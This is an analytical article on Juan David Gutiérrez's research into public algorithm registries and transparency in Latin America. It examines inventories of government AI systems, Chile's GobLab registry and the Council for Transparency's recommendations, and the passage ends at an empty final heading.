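# Juan David Gutiérrez on public algorithm transparency and registries in Latin America

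## The argument for registries of public algorithms

Juan David Gutiérrez, an associate professor at the School of Government of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, Colombia, studies how Latin American governments use algorithms and what they tell the public about them. He argues that the law should require states to disclose these systems, and that public registries are one of the main ways to do so. He holds a doctorate in public policy from Oxford University, according to his OpenGlobalRights author page. He leads the Systems of Public Algorithms project at Los Andes and, according to his profile at St Antony's College, Oxford, advises several United Nations agencies on AI governance. He and Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa co-led a project on algorithmic transparency at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative now integrated with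 the OECD.

A public algorithm is a computer system that a public body uses to make, support or carry out its decisions or services. A Chilean family with a school-age child may deal with several. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a draft report for GPAI, describe a chatbot that helps parents look up schools, an algorithm in the Ministry of Education's admission system that assigns the child a place, and an early-warning system that later looks for pupils at risk of dropping out. People often go through such a sequence without being fully aware of it. Researchers call software that replaces or assists an official's decision, as in the admission system, an automated decision-making (ADM) system. Some ADM systems run on AI, while others follow a sequence of fixed rules.

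A registry of public algorithms is a published list that describes each system, typically giving its name, its purpose and the office that runs it. Gutiérrez also calls a registry a "repository". A ministry or city may keep an official registry, and a university or civil society group may build an independent one. In the final version of the GPAI report, from November 2024, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena counted 83 registries worldwide, including a few that were unfinished or defunct. Public bodies had published 70 of the 83.

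### From a right to a binding rule

Gutiérrez made his case most directly in *Why does algorithmic transparency matter and what can we do about it?*, an April 2025 essay for the human rights website OpenGlobalRights. He opens by recalling that an official of an international organization once asked him what algorithmic transparency is for, beyond "the good vibes of human rights". The question unsettled him because he thinks the connection with human rights is reason enough.

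Most states already recognise the right to information. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information, and 114 countries guarantee some access to it in law or policy, especially when the state holds it. Gutiérrez gives the hypothetical example of a public body that secretly uses an ADM system to decide who is eligible for a benefit, and wrongly excludes people as a result. The secrecy infringes their right to information, but it also damages their right to due process, their protection against discrimination and their claim to the benefit itself. People who do not know that software was involved in a decision will find it difficult to contest.

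He then claims that the "market" will not produce disclosure and that non-binding ethical frameworks for AI are not enough to hold a state to account. He offers little argument for the claim about the market. Arriagada and Garrido (2024) supply some of the missing reasons in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, the GPAI project's volume of recommendations, where they explain why public bodies report so few of their systems. Often no law requires agencies to report, and they face no sanction if they don't. Agencies may also fear a public backlash against automation or expect people to misread technical detail. Arriagada and Garrido add that most governments do not yet see how a registry would benefit them.

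Gutiérrez has better evidence on ethics frameworks. He cites a review of 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 165 of which included the principles of transparency, explainability and auditability. Yet in a conference abstract, *Algorithmic transparency of automated decision-making systems*, he observes that only a handful of governments actively inform citizens about their use of these systems. Requesting the information has not reliably worked either. Civil society organizations in Colombia and Spain had to go to court after their requests for information about algorithms were refused.

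This evidence supports the claim that voluntary principles have produced little, but it doesn't show whether binding rules do better. The United States offers some evidence that they do. It had 37 of the 75 active registries in the GPAI count, which Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena attribute partly to a 2020 executive order requiring each federal agency to inventory its AI uses. But some of those inventories contain only a project's name and a short summary, so a mandate can produce registries without making them informative. Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about Colombia in *Transparencia algorítmica y Estado Abierto en Colombia*, finding that binding transparency rules do not guarantee that transparency achieves its aims.

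The rules he wants would settle what types of information about ADM systems public bodies must make available, and by what means. He does not think drafters need to start from nothing, since Chile, the United Kingdom and Australia have already issued standards or guidelines. He quotes Chile's at most length. They come from the Council for Transparency (CPLT), the autonomous body that oversees the country's access-to-information law, and recommend that public bodies keep information about certain ADM systems permanently on their websites and update it at least monthly. The systems concerned are those that affect fundamental rights or access to services, subsidies and other benefits. For each one the public body should give, among other things:

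- its name, version and date
- the processes in which officials use it
- its purpose and how it works
- the types of data it uses
- who owns the rights to it
- where to send queries or complaints

This choice of model is in some tension with Gutiérrez's argument, because the Chilean recommendations are voluntary, as Arriagada and Garrido point out, and he considers voluntary instruments insufficient. He is best read as borrowing their content and asking for it to be binding. He does not say who should enforce the rules or what should happen to a ministry that ignores them. These are awkward gaps in an argument that rests on the weakness of voluntary commitments.

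Gutiérrez gives responsibilities to companies, universities and civil society organizations as well as the state. He argues that states should write the rules, set up mechanisms for complying with them, and consult affected communities from a system's design through to its evaluation. Technology companies should document their models' limitations, likely biases and foreseeable risks in plain language. Universities and civil society organizations should carry out external audits, develop their own assessment tools and create instruments such as online registries. So the essay is mainly a case for compulsory disclosure, with registries as one of several means. The reasons for preferring a registry to other means come mostly from his work with colleagues.

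### What counts as transparency

In the slides *Sistemas automatizados de toma de decisiones en el sector público colombiano*, Gutiérrez (2023) divides algorithmic transparency into accessibility and explainability. Accessibility means that people can get key information about the algorithms an organization uses, which may include the source code, the model, the data and how officials govern the system. Explainability means that they can also get a humanly understandable explanation of when, how and why an algorithmic decision came about.

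A Spanish case in the GPAI report shows that an algorithm may not be transparent even when its source code is public. In September 2020, more than 200 researchers and academics wrote to Spain's government asking for "maximum transparency" about Radar Covid, its contact-tracing app. The government released the source code four days later. Some researchers replied that this was only a first step and questioned whether it was enough to make the algorithm transparent. Few citizens can read source code, and those who can may still not learn from it how a health service acts on the app's results.

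Gutiérrez and his co-authors also use a stricter standard, meaningful transparency, which requires disclosing enough for an outsider to judge how the system, and the body using it, perform. Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez take the idea from the American legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who contrast it with "perfect" transparency, meaning complete knowledge of an algorithm's rules and of how its makers built and validated it. Meaningful transparency requires only enough knowledge to approve or disapprove of the algorithm's performance. This narrower demand is more useful for holding a government to account. A public body can publish a lot of information and still fall well short of it. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena use the term performative transparency for cases where a state publishes information to look efficient and innovative, without enabling anyone to check its systems.

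To make the standard concrete, Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez listed 61 items that a public body could disclose across five stages of a system's life.

| Stage | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conception and design | 13 | How the body defined the problem; whether it considered non-technological solutions; cost and funding |
| Data | 9 | Where the data come from; whether they include personal data, and for what purpose; their quality |
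| Model development | 15 | Source code; logic of the decision process; outside suppliers; purchasing procedure |
| Use and monitoring | 17 | Office in charge; decisions the system supports; rates of false positives and negatives; how to challenge a decision |
| Accountability | 7 | Findings of audits and human rights studies; whom the system benefits and whom it harms |

The authors think ordering the items by stage helps assign responsibility, because it shows who should disclose the information and answer for what went wrong at each stage. They offer the list as a starting point for a future standard, and accept that riskier systems may have to meet stricter requirements. They do not rank the 61 items, so anyone drafting a rule from the list would still have to decide which ones to require for a chatbot about water cuts and which for a benefits system. Most of the argument with ministries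 would probably be about that decision.

Under the stricter standard, error rates and audit findings matter far more than a system's name or the address of its help desk. None of the Chilean items that Gutiérrez picks out in his essay concerns errors, audits or effects, so a ministry could publish all of them and outsiders still could not tell whether the system works. Existing registries have the same weakness. *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, a set of slides from February 2026 (Gutiérrez, 2026), lists costs, procurement, audits, results and effects as matters that still lack transparency.

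The distinction also bears on his main example of harm, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. He describes a biased algorithm that singled out people for investigation over possible misuse of subsidies, with false positives that led the government to discriminate against thousands. He writes that public awareness of the tool's existence and operation could have prevented the injustice, but he gives no evidence for this strong claim. Knowledge of the tool would have had to reach someone who could test it, and then someone who could stop it. A registry entry with error rates for different groups of claimants might have exposed the bias, but one with only a name and a stated purpose would not have.

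### Eight reasons, and what they rest on

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena give eight reasons why algorithmic transparency matters for a democracy. Together, these reasons answer the official's question more fully than Gutiérrez thinks he has to.

Transparency about public algorithms gives effect to the right of access to information. It also helps people exercise other rights. They need to know how the state provides health care or schooling so they can obtain it, and how it reached a decision about their liberty so they can defend themselves.

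Three of the arguments for transparency concern oversight. Transparency is a pillar of the Open Government programmes that many national and local governments have joined. It also makes possible other principles of responsible AI, such as accountability and explainability. And it lets citizens and their organizations check whether a system complies with the law and how public bodies spend money.

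The remaining three concern efficiency. Governments can see what they are investing in algorithms and avoid paying twice for the same thing, public bodies can learn from their peers' experience, and technology companies can find out what governments want to buy.

These reasons need different kinds of support. If people have a right to information that the state holds, the state owes it to them even if studies show that few people visit registries. Much the same is true of due process, since a person cannot answer a decision whose grounds are secret. The Open Government reason depends on what governments have pledged, which anyone can look up. On accountability, Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez follow the communication scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos in treating the information that transparency provides as necessary for accountability but not always enough to produce it. Accountability requires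 some information almost by definition, but whether a given disclosure leads to accountability is an empirical question.

The citizen oversight argument and the three efficiency arguments rest entirely on factual claims. They hold only if organizations use the information, officials consult one another's entries before buying, and the savings exceed the cost of keeping the registry up to date. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena admit that the literature has not sufficiently explored what registries contribute. This gap matters a good deal to a finance ministry deciding whether to pay for a registry, though it hardly affects the argument from rights.

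The argument from rights also has a gap. A right to information is primarily a right to request it and get an answer, so a state could fully honour that right without ever publishing a registry. Justifying a registry requires a reason for the state to publish information before anyone asks for it.

### Publishing and answering

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena classify transparency instruments by what prompts disclosure. Disclosure is proactive (in their terms, "supply-driven") when a public body publishes information on its own initiative, and reactive ("demand-driven") when it responds to a citizen's request or to an order from a judge or another authority.

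Registries are the main proactive instrument in use, and the authors suggest three others. A public body that keeps receiving the same question could publish the answer. Laws in Mexico, Slovenia and the United States already provide for this for government information in general, but the authors knew of no case involving algorithms. A website could display a notice whenever someone starts a procedure that involves an ADM system, as sites now do for privacy. Public bodies could also publish the results of their audits and evaluations.

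The argument for publishing information without waiting for requests is that people request it only if they already suspect there is something to ask about. The Chilean parents will not write to the ministry about an early-warning system they have never heard of. The paper adopts a definition of transparency instruments as tools that let people learn that systems are in use and then demand answers about them. Under this definition, a registry makes requests possible by first telling people which systems exist.

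A registry does not make information requests unnecessary. Arriagada and Garrido observe that a registry shows when algorithms operate but generally not how they operated in a particular case. A mother can learn from an entry on the school admission system that an algorithm assigns places, and perhaps by what criteria, but not why her daughter got the school across town. To learn that, she has to request an explanation or be given one automatically, and if the ministry refuses, she needs an order from someone with the power to issue one. In 2017, a teacher in Catalonia asked for the source code of the program that selected the examiners for university entrance tests, which no registry entry would have contained. The region's technology centre refused, and the commission that guarantees access to public information ordered it to hand the code over.

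The two kinds of disclosure can also influence each other. Chile's CPLT began to study algorithmic transparency partly because of a rise in complaints about unanswered requests in matters where public bodies had used ADM systems. A body that publishes a clear account of how it allocates subsidies may not have to answer hundreds of separate requests.

Arriagada and Garrido prioritize registries where a system has a continuous, direct effect on large numbers of people, as in health, education, justice or social security. They think answering requests may be enough where the effect is limited or the system serves only internal purposes. They also warn that registries need trained staff and solid infrastructure, and that a government short of both may do better with reactive methods. This weakens the case for a separate registry in every small municipality more than the case for a single national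 registry, which could spread the cost.

### What may stay secret

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena accept that data protection, intellectual property, cybersecurity and the confidentiality of defence activities may each limit disclosure. In the OpenGlobalRights essay, Gutiérrez makes a fairly broad concession on intellectual property, writing that a government body that buys a proprietary AI tool cannot publicly disclose algorithms protected by such rights.

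How much these limits would hide depends on how officials read them. Under a narrow reading, most of the 61 items required for meaningful transparency could still be published. Intellectual property and cybersecurity bear mainly on the source code, and perhaps on parts of the system's architecture. Data protection bars the release of people's records, but a ministry can still say which categories of data a system uses. Unless a supplier's contract declares them confidential, the ministry can also publish the system's purpose, price, supplier, error rates and appeal procedure, since none of these reveals code or personal records.

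Public bodies have often interpreted the exceptions to disclosure broadly. In 2019 a citizen of El Salvador requested the source code of computer systems at the Ministry of Health. The country's access-to-information institute decided that publication could make the state vulnerable, and ordered that 49 systems stay reserved for seven years. In Colombia the government withheld the code of its pandemic app, CoronApp, on grounds that included security and personal data. The Constitutional Court rejected both objections in February 2025, as the law firm OlarteMoure reports in *Algorithmic transparency*.

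The reach of the defence exception depends on how "defence" is defined. Gutiérrez counts 721 AI systems in operation in the Latin American and Caribbean public sector. Only five belong to defence, though an inventory built on public information would miss any that armed forces keep secret. Another 163 belong to citizen security, the largest category. If "defence" included policing, the exception would cover nearly a quarter of the known systems, including many that can directly affect a person's liberty.

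Another reason for secrecy is that people may use what they learn about an algorithm to manipulate its result. Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez mention this but leave it largely unexamined. Arriagada and Garrido give the example of an audit agency whose targets could evade its checks if they knew the metrics and parameters. They propose graded disclosure, in which the agency keeps the parameters secret but still tells people that an automated process operates at a certain point in their dealings with it. A registry suits this arrangement because an entry can be short. The same approach would work for most code under intellectual property protection, and the 2023 list already includes the restrictions such rights impose on the system. A ministry that withheld the code would still have to name the system and state the restriction, so a citizen who doubted the restriction would know what to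 challenge.

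## Inventories of the systems governments use

Few governments have to tell the public which algorithms they run, so Gutiérrez and his colleagues have compiled their own lists from the available evidence. They began with Colombia, where nobody had mapped the state's use of these systems. Gutiérrez reported in his 2023 slides that the team had used more than 300 sources to find 113 automated decision-making (ADM) systems in 51 public bodies, and had described each system by 40 variables. *Publicaciones académicas*, a page of abstracts from the Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos project, which he leads, lists 97 of the systems as in operation, 14 as in pilot and two as discontinued.

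The team took its definition of an ADM system from the legal scholar Rashida Richardson. A system qualifies if it uses computation to aid or replace a government's decisions, judgments or implementation of policy, and if this affects people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. The Colombian list includes both AI and robotic process automation (RPA), in which software repeats fixed steps a clerk would otherwise carry out.

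In practice the team takes a broad view of what affects people. Entries on the Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos website include a virtual assistant for customers of Bogotá's water company, a chatbot with information about elections, and a tool for searching the case law of the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that deals with crimes from Colombia's armed conflict. The search tool could influence a judgment. The water company's assistant probably has little effect on anyone's rights, but it counts as much toward the total as a system that decides who receives a benefit. In March 2025, 100 of the 338 active Colombian systems were chatbots.

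### How the team builds and revises the lists

The School of Government at Los Andes launched Systems of Public Algorithms on 18 March 2025 and funds it. In the first report, *Informe de los Repositorios 1.0*, Gutiérrez, Muñoz-Cadena and colleagues (2025) credit María Paz Hermosilla with inspiring the project. She directs GobLab, the Chilean university laboratory that runs an independent registry there.

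The project keeps two inventories of systems, alongside a database of AI regulation. One covers AI systems in the public sectors of Latin America and the Caribbean and records 25 variables for each. The other covers ADM systems in Colombia and records 59. Both include pilots, suspended or dropped systems, and systems used by local governments and state companies. The variables include a system's status, the kind of body that runs it, its technical function (such as recognition or forecasting) and whether it handles personal data. For Colombian systems, the team also looks for the funder, the cost, a procurement record and any published results. Anyone can download the data.

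The team compiles the regional inventory from published material such as official websites, press reports, academic articles and technology companies' reports. It also draws on existing registries in six countries and on international lists of AI tools in courts and parliaments. Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0*, note that 38% of the regional systems had not appeared in any other registry. The inventory therefore adds to public knowledge, although more than half of the systems were already listed elsewhere.

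In Colombia the team also sent information requests to public bodies, observed some systems directly, and used the replies that public bodies had sent to the National Planning Department when it wrote to them. So the Colombian inventory depends partly on reactive disclosure.

The team issues numbered versions of each inventory, adding new entries and recoding old ones. Between March and May 2025, the Colombian list gained 17 active systems. The number in executive bodies fell from 233 to 211, while the number in universities and state companies rose from 63 to 102. The team must have reclassified at least 22 systems. A reader who missed this might conclude that universities and state companies had suddenly adopted many more systems.

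### What the totals measure

| Date of data | AI systems in the region | ADM systems in Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 735 | 383 |
| May 2025 (English report dated July) | 772 | 400 |
| February 2026 | 929 | not given |
| First anniversary (March 2026) | over 1,000 | over 400 |

The last row comes from an anniversary post in which Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos reports that the regional systems are in 27 countries. The project has kept updating its data since then. In July 2026, Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) released version 2.1 of a companion list, *Global Database of AI Guidelines in the Public Sector*.

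The totals in the table partly reflect governments adopting AI, but they also rise when the team searches harder. The regional inventory gained 37 systems between March and May 2025, 13 of them in Peru. Peru's count rose from 26 to 39 after two colleagues there, Verónica Rojas Montes and Gianfranco Mejía Trujillo, sent leads to the team. That increase was due more to what the team learned in those two months than to anything Peru's government did.

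A similar doubt applies to the larger rise that followed. In May 2025 no country except Colombia had more than 122 entries of any status. By February 2026, according to Gutiérrez, the two leading countries had 190 and 186 systems in operation, so at least one country other than Colombia had gained 64 or more in nine months. The totals alone don't show whether its government was buying systems quickly or the team had found a good new list.

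Of the 929 systems in February 2026, 721 were in operation and 79 in pilot. Another 53 were pilots that had never become full services, and governments had suspended 26 systems and discontinued 50. About one system in seven had therefore stopped or stalled. The May 2025 data had 42 suspended or discontinued systems, compared with 76 in February, but it also had 89 whose status the team could not determine. The February data had no systems in that category, so some of the apparent increase is probably due to better information about old entries.

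Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Colombia had 259 of the 772 AI systems in May 2025, a third of the total and more than twice as many as Brazil, which has about four times Colombia's population. Gutiérrez and his co-authors acknowledge that a country's count depends on how much its public sector discloses, and that the countries with the most entries also have registries of their own. The team's location probably matters too. Researchers in Bogotá know the local agencies and read the local press, and the report mentions information requests and direct observation only for the Colombian inventory.

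The number of systems counted in a country also depends on how its government organizes services. Argentina has a single national chatbot, Tina, which handles more than 446 procedures for 55 agencies. Colombia has 24 chatbots run by different national bodies. Colombia's higher count may reflect a lack of coordination among its agencies rather than more automation.

Even in Colombia, the team has missed many systems. In an official survey for 2021, 233 of 2,939 public bodies (8%) reported using AI, RPA or both. The 2023 map found systems in 51 bodies, and the May 2025 inventory found active ones in 166, still fewer than the 233 in the survey. Some of the 233 may have automated only internal paperwork that would not meet Richardson's definition, and some may have exaggerated their use.

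### Leading uses and hidden ones

Citizen security is the most common use, with 163 of the 721 systems known to be operating in the region in February 2026, followed by justice with 131 (18%) and health with 62 (9%). About two in five are therefore used in policing or the courts, which supports Gutiérrez's argument from human rights.

Systems that decide on benefits, the subject of his main hypothetical, made up only 2% of the region's active AI systems in May 2025. But the number of systems is a poor guide to the number of people affected. Under a 2023 Colombian law, a single income register, which uses an algorithm to estimate what people earn and would count as one entry in an inventory, is to become the only instrument for targeting subsidies and social programmes.

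The inventories are least reliable where the state has most reason to be secretive. Gutiérrez and his co-authors think secrecy most likely explains the low number of defence systems. Policing systems may be undercounted for the same reason. In the Colombian inventory of May 2025, only 23 of 355 active systems (6%) were for citizen security, far below the regional share. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the Colombian list includes robotic process automation and pilots. Still, Gutiérrez concluded in 2023 that Colombia's security and police systems were missing from the public record, and the later data does not suggest that this has changed.

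### Money, contracts and results

The Colombian inventory is most useful for assessing how much the public can find out about the systems it has heard of, which does not require a complete count. Gutiérrez and colleagues looked for four types of information about the 355 systems in operation or pilot.

| Public information on | Found | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Source of funding | 46 (13%) | 309 (87%) |
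| Amount invested | 99 (28%) | 256 (72%) |
| Procurement, on the state's contracting platforms | 48 (14%) | 307 (86%) |
| Results | 103 (29%) | 252 (71%) |

These percentages come from the counts. The report itself gives 73% for the systems without results, which does not match 252 out of 355.

If people do not know who paid for a system, they cannot ask whether the funder influenced what it does. Public bodies work with outside partners. Cali's city government, for example, runs a chatbot called Bella in alliance with the Swiss NGO Swisscontact. A city council also needs to know whether outside money is keeping a service going, since it may have to fund the service itself later.

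Missing cost information hurts other public bodies as well as taxpayers. A town that wants a chatbot has no price to compare with a supplier's offer, and an auditor cannot compare what a system cost with what it saved. The efficiency arguments for transparency are weak if seven in ten entries lack a figure. The situation does not seem to be improving. The 2023 map had cost information for 30% of its systems, while the 2025 inventory, with more than three times as many entries, had it for 28%.

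A procurement record can show who supplied the system and on what terms. Without one, competitors and journalists cannot check whether the purchase was fair, and a person harmed by an error may be unable to find out which company built the software or whether it had agreed to correct mistakes. But a missing record does not prove that anyone hid a contract. Only about 40% of Colombia's public contracting by value goes through electronic platforms, according to *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026). A public body may also have built the system with its own staff, received it free, or bought it as part of a larger software package. For that study, Colombia's procurement agency examined public contracts with AI components from 2020 to 2024. Somebody could match those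 contracts against the inventory to see how many of the 307 gaps have an innocent explanation. Until then, the procurement figure is the hardest of the four to interpret.

The lack of results is the most serious gap. Someone who thinks a system has treated them wrongly cannot find out whether it often makes the same mistake, and officials deciding whether to renew it have no public evidence to defend their decision. Where results exist, they come mostly from an interested party, since the public body itself was the source for 79 of the 103 systems. These self-reported results are better than nothing, but they fall well short of meaningful transparency.

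The inventory's weaknesses affect its totals more than they affect this finding. The team can list only systems that have left some trace, and public bodies have presumably disclosed even less about the ones it missed. Adding those systems would probably raise the share without published results above 71%. The main way the figure could be too high is if some results exist where the team did not look. The public bodies responsible would then be somewhat less secretive than they appear, but a citizen with less time and training than the team would be unlikely to find the results either.

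## Registries compared: Chile's and those elsewhere

Most other countries' registries have the same gaps as the Colombian inventory. For their GPAI report, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena searched for registries worldwide and checked what each one published as of August 2024. They counted only registries that were publicly available online and gave minimal details of systems in the executive branch, such as each system's name, its purpose and the public body using it. They excluded lists of private companies' algorithms, lists of incidents, lists limited to the courts or to a single technology, and totals that didn't identify individual systems. A Catalan observatory of AI in health care, for example, reported 156 tools without naming them.

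Of the 83 registries found, 75 were active, five were under construction and three had gone offline. National bodies published 49 of the 83, cities and regions 17, civil society groups and private organizations eight, universities five and supranational bodies four. The United States had the most active registries, with 37, followed by the Netherlands with 14, France with four and Colombia with three.

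A count of registries is a rough measure. Six of the 37 American ones, including those of the Peace Corps and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recorded no systems. These six seem to fail the paper's test of minimal content, and without them the worldwide total of active registries falls to 69.

Latin America had five active registries outside Colombia.

| Country | Publisher | Systems | Fields |
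|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez (GobLab) | 101 | 19 |
| Brazil | Civil society organization | 39 | 22 |
| Uruguay | National digital government agency | 27 | 21 |
| Argentina | Think tank | 10 | 20 |
| Mexico | University (CIDE) | 3 | 5 |

Only Uruguay's registry is official. It held 27 entries, while the four independent registries held 153 in total, so in most of these countries the public depends on a few researchers and activists, and on their funders, for this information. Independent registries can also disappear. The Inter-American Development Bank's registry, which covered the whole region, was already offline.

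### What registries leave out

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena compared the registries with the 2023 list of items that a public body could disclose. The most common items were the system's name (in 69 registries), a description of what it does (68) and the unit in charge (52). The rest of the top ten were the system's architecture and techniques, its status, its data sources, whether the public body built it in-house, a contact, whether it uses personal data, and information about the source code. Only 23 registries disclosed whether an outside developer had built the system, and nine named the developer.

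They found no registry that published any of these 11 items:

- how officials measure the system's objectives
- how far it has achieved them
- feasibility studies, or assessments of risk and impact
- the process for building or acquiring it
- procurement procedures
- the quality of its data
- who updates the database, and how often
- who can access the data
- whether the people affected know about the system and get an explanation of its influence
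- whether officials overturn its decisions
- its good and bad effects, and who benefited or suffered

The third gap is not quite total, since San José, in California, publishes the results of an impact questionnaire, according to the paper. But an outsider would need most of the missing items to judge a system. For example, officials' review is probably a formality if they never overturn the software's recommendations, but no registry lets a reader find out whether they do.

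Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena suggest several explanations: governments may be unable or unwilling to evaluate their tools, suppliers may hold intellectual property rights, and officials may worry about cybersecurity. The first seems the most important. Publishing how often officials reverse a decision would not reveal trade secrets or help hackers, so the figure is more likely missing because nobody has counted.

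### How GobLab builds its registry

In the GPAI project's volume of case studies, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) compare Chile's independent registry with official ones from the European Union and the United Kingdom. They interviewed one person who ran each registry and six contributors or users. Gutiérrez co-led the project, but Arriagada and Garrido wrote both this volume and the recommendations. They belong to Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, GobLab's university, and Garrido had co-written an earlier GobLab study. Their praise for the Chilean registry therefore deserves some caution, though they are frank about its faults.

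GobLab launched the registry in 2021 with 25 systems. The idea came from an open-data project at New York University, and the original aim was to encourage innovation by showing officials what data science could do for public services. Transparency later became a second goal. The team had found that information requests were costly and public bodies seldom answered them, so it decided to use press releases, social media, official websites and tender documents.

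That choice limits which systems the registry can include. In 2021 GobLab and the Council for Transparency (CPLT) used information requests to gather data on 90 systems. Only 11 of them had any publicly available information, so a registry built from public sources alone would have missed the other 79.

Research assistants look for candidate systems and draft a form for each. An editorial committee meets monthly to accept each system, reject it or keep it under observation. The committee includes GobLab staff, outside researchers, and officials from the CPLT and the government's digital secretariat. To be included, a system must automate or partly automate decisions, be in use in a Chilean public institution, and have at least one source from that institution. The last condition excludes systems known only through rumour, but it also means that a public body can keep a system out of the registry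 by disclosing nothing about it.

The Los Andes inventories are broader because they include pilots and abandoned systems and draw on sources outside the institution. But both projects still depend heavily on what governments choose to publish.

GobLab's website gives 17 fields for each system, and the downloadable file adds the amount of money and the currency. The fields include the institution and unit, the system's objective, a description, its launch date and status, its funding, whether it uses personal data, whether it counts as AI, and links to the sources. One field assigns each system to a United Nations Sustainable Development Goal. A researcher told Arriagada and Garrido that this was a handy way to find cases, but it seems unlikely to help a benefit claimant. The Los Andes inventory of Colombian systems has 59 fields, including procurement and published results, which GobLab's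 lacks.

Funding is a constant problem for the registry, which GobLab pays for with income from its training and consulting work. The committee members are volunteers. Assistants usually leave after three to six months, and each has tended to store and classify information differently. The team has had to correct entries that labelled simple algorithms as AI.

GobLab uses a form on the website to ask readers why they came and to invite comments on the categories, the fields or the site. After reviewing the responses in 2022, the team added open-data downloads, improved the site on mobile phones, standardised the descriptions and created the field for the unit responsible. In 2024 it was adding a field for beneficiaries at a reader's suggestion. GobLab also publicises individual algorithms on social media. People have written to it on YouTube to ask who created a system, and it helped a woman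 from a hospital in Melipilla meet a university team that had built a tool for another hospital.

Little is known about the registry's readers beyond such anecdotes. The team checks visitor numbers about twice a year but has not analysed them. The known users are mostly academics, journalists and public officials. The registry's clearest effect so far has been on policy. The discovery of 90 largely undocumented systems led the CPLT to design its own transparency instrument.

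### The Council's recommendations and its check

The Consejo para la Transparencia (CPLT, 2024) adopted its recommendations in August 2024, after observing that public bodies had no common way to show which systems they used. The recommendations apply to ministries, municipalities, the armed forces and the police, among others. They cover systems that support or replace an official's decision that ends in a formal administrative act, but exclude spreadsheets, plain databases and pilots.

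Each public body should open an "algorithmic transparency" section on its own website. Arriagada and Garrido explain that the section has three parts: the systems in use, the services or procedures that use them, and how the systems work in general, including their logic and the categories of data. This spreads the information across separate pages, but GobLab could gather it into its registry if public bodies used open formats.

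The CPLT debated whether to make the instrument compulsory and settled on recommendations. The text also restates some existing legal duties, which may be more useful than the recommendations to a citizen who is refused information. Chile's transparency law already applies to these systems, and public bodies cannot lawfully keep information secret because a system is technically complex or opaque. If part of a document must stay secret, they still have to release the rest.

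In September 2025 the CPLT checked public bodies' algorithmic transparency by sending information requests to 18 central government bodies and inspecting websites. It concentrated on systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and services. Its report, Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), is dated May 2026, and news outlets covered it in June. Nine of the 18 bodies said they had systems in use, and six of those nine lacked the recommended section. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) gives the number of bodies with systems as ten but lists only nine.

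The CPLT also looked at ten bodies that did have the section. Three published information broadly as recommended, and the other seven declared that they had no such systems. Such a declaration is useful if true, but somebody has to check it.

The information requests tested a binding duty, since the law obliges these bodies to answer. One of the 18 replied late, and five did not hand over everything the CPLT asked for. All five were among the nine that used automated systems, and they included the education undersecretariat, which runs the school admission system. Of the nine bodies with something to disclose, four met their legal duty in full and three had the voluntary section. The comparison is crude because the numbers are tiny, the two tasks differ, and, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo, the CPLT picked bodies that it thought might use such systems. Still, it gives little support to the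 idea that a legal obligation alone is enough. The CPLT suspects that poor record-keeping explains the failures. If it is right, a new duty to publish would have to come with a duty to keep the records.

### What a refused applicant could learn

The Instituto de Previsión Social, Chile's social security institute, told the CPLT that it uses an automated system in connection with the Universal Guaranteed Pension. If the institute refused a woman the pension, she might look for an explanation.

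A record with GobLab's fields would show her that software plays a part, which unit runs it, what it is for and whether it uses personal data. She could also see when it began operating and follow links to official sources, so she would at least know where to write. But the record would not show which condition she had failed, what data the system held about her, whether those data were correct or how often people were wrongly refused. It also would not show whether an official had reviewed the result, because none of the three registries in the GPAI case studies has a field for human control.

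A page that followed the CPLT's recommendations would help her somewhat more. If it listed household income among the categories of data, she would know to check what the state had recorded for her household. She would also learn where to complain. But she still wouldn't know why she was refused, and to find out she would have to request the information or challenge the decision. A member of the GobLab team similarly described the registry to Arriagada and Garrido as a starting point that makes such steps possible. The next step might still be difficult, since the institute was one of the five bodies that gave the CPLT incomplete answers.

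### Detail and coverage elsewhere

Arriagada and Garrido checked the three registries in their case studies for 36 kinds of information. The totals below add up their counts for each stage of a system's life.

| Registry (autumn 2024) | Systems | Fields | Kinds of information, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, GobLab | 101 | 17–19 | 9 |
| European Union, Public Sector Tech Watch | 1,666 | 46 | 9 |
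| United Kingdom, Algorithmic Transparency Records | 9 | 37–72 | 18 |

The number of fields is a poor guide to how much a registry discloses. The European registry has more than twice as many as GobLab's but covers no more kinds of information, because many of its fields classify the same system in different ways. Its staff want to promote innovation and put officials in touch with developers, and they said that transparency was not the registry's purpose. One researcher found that a listed tool at Italy's anti-corruption authority had never got beyond a pilot.

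The British records are by far the most detailed, with sections on risks and impact assessments. They are also slow to produce. Officials in the relevant department spend weeks or sometimes months filling in a long form, then get clearance much as they would for a press release. A central team checks the text before publication. Three years after the project began, there were nine records, although the government had by then announced that departments would have to use the standard.

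The Dutch government's registry had far more entries, 347 in August 2024, but still missed most of what it should have covered. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena cite an October 2024 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which found that the registry included only 5% of the AI systems that central government bodies had reported. The auditors could find this gap only by comparing the registry with a second list.

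### The case against voluntary registries

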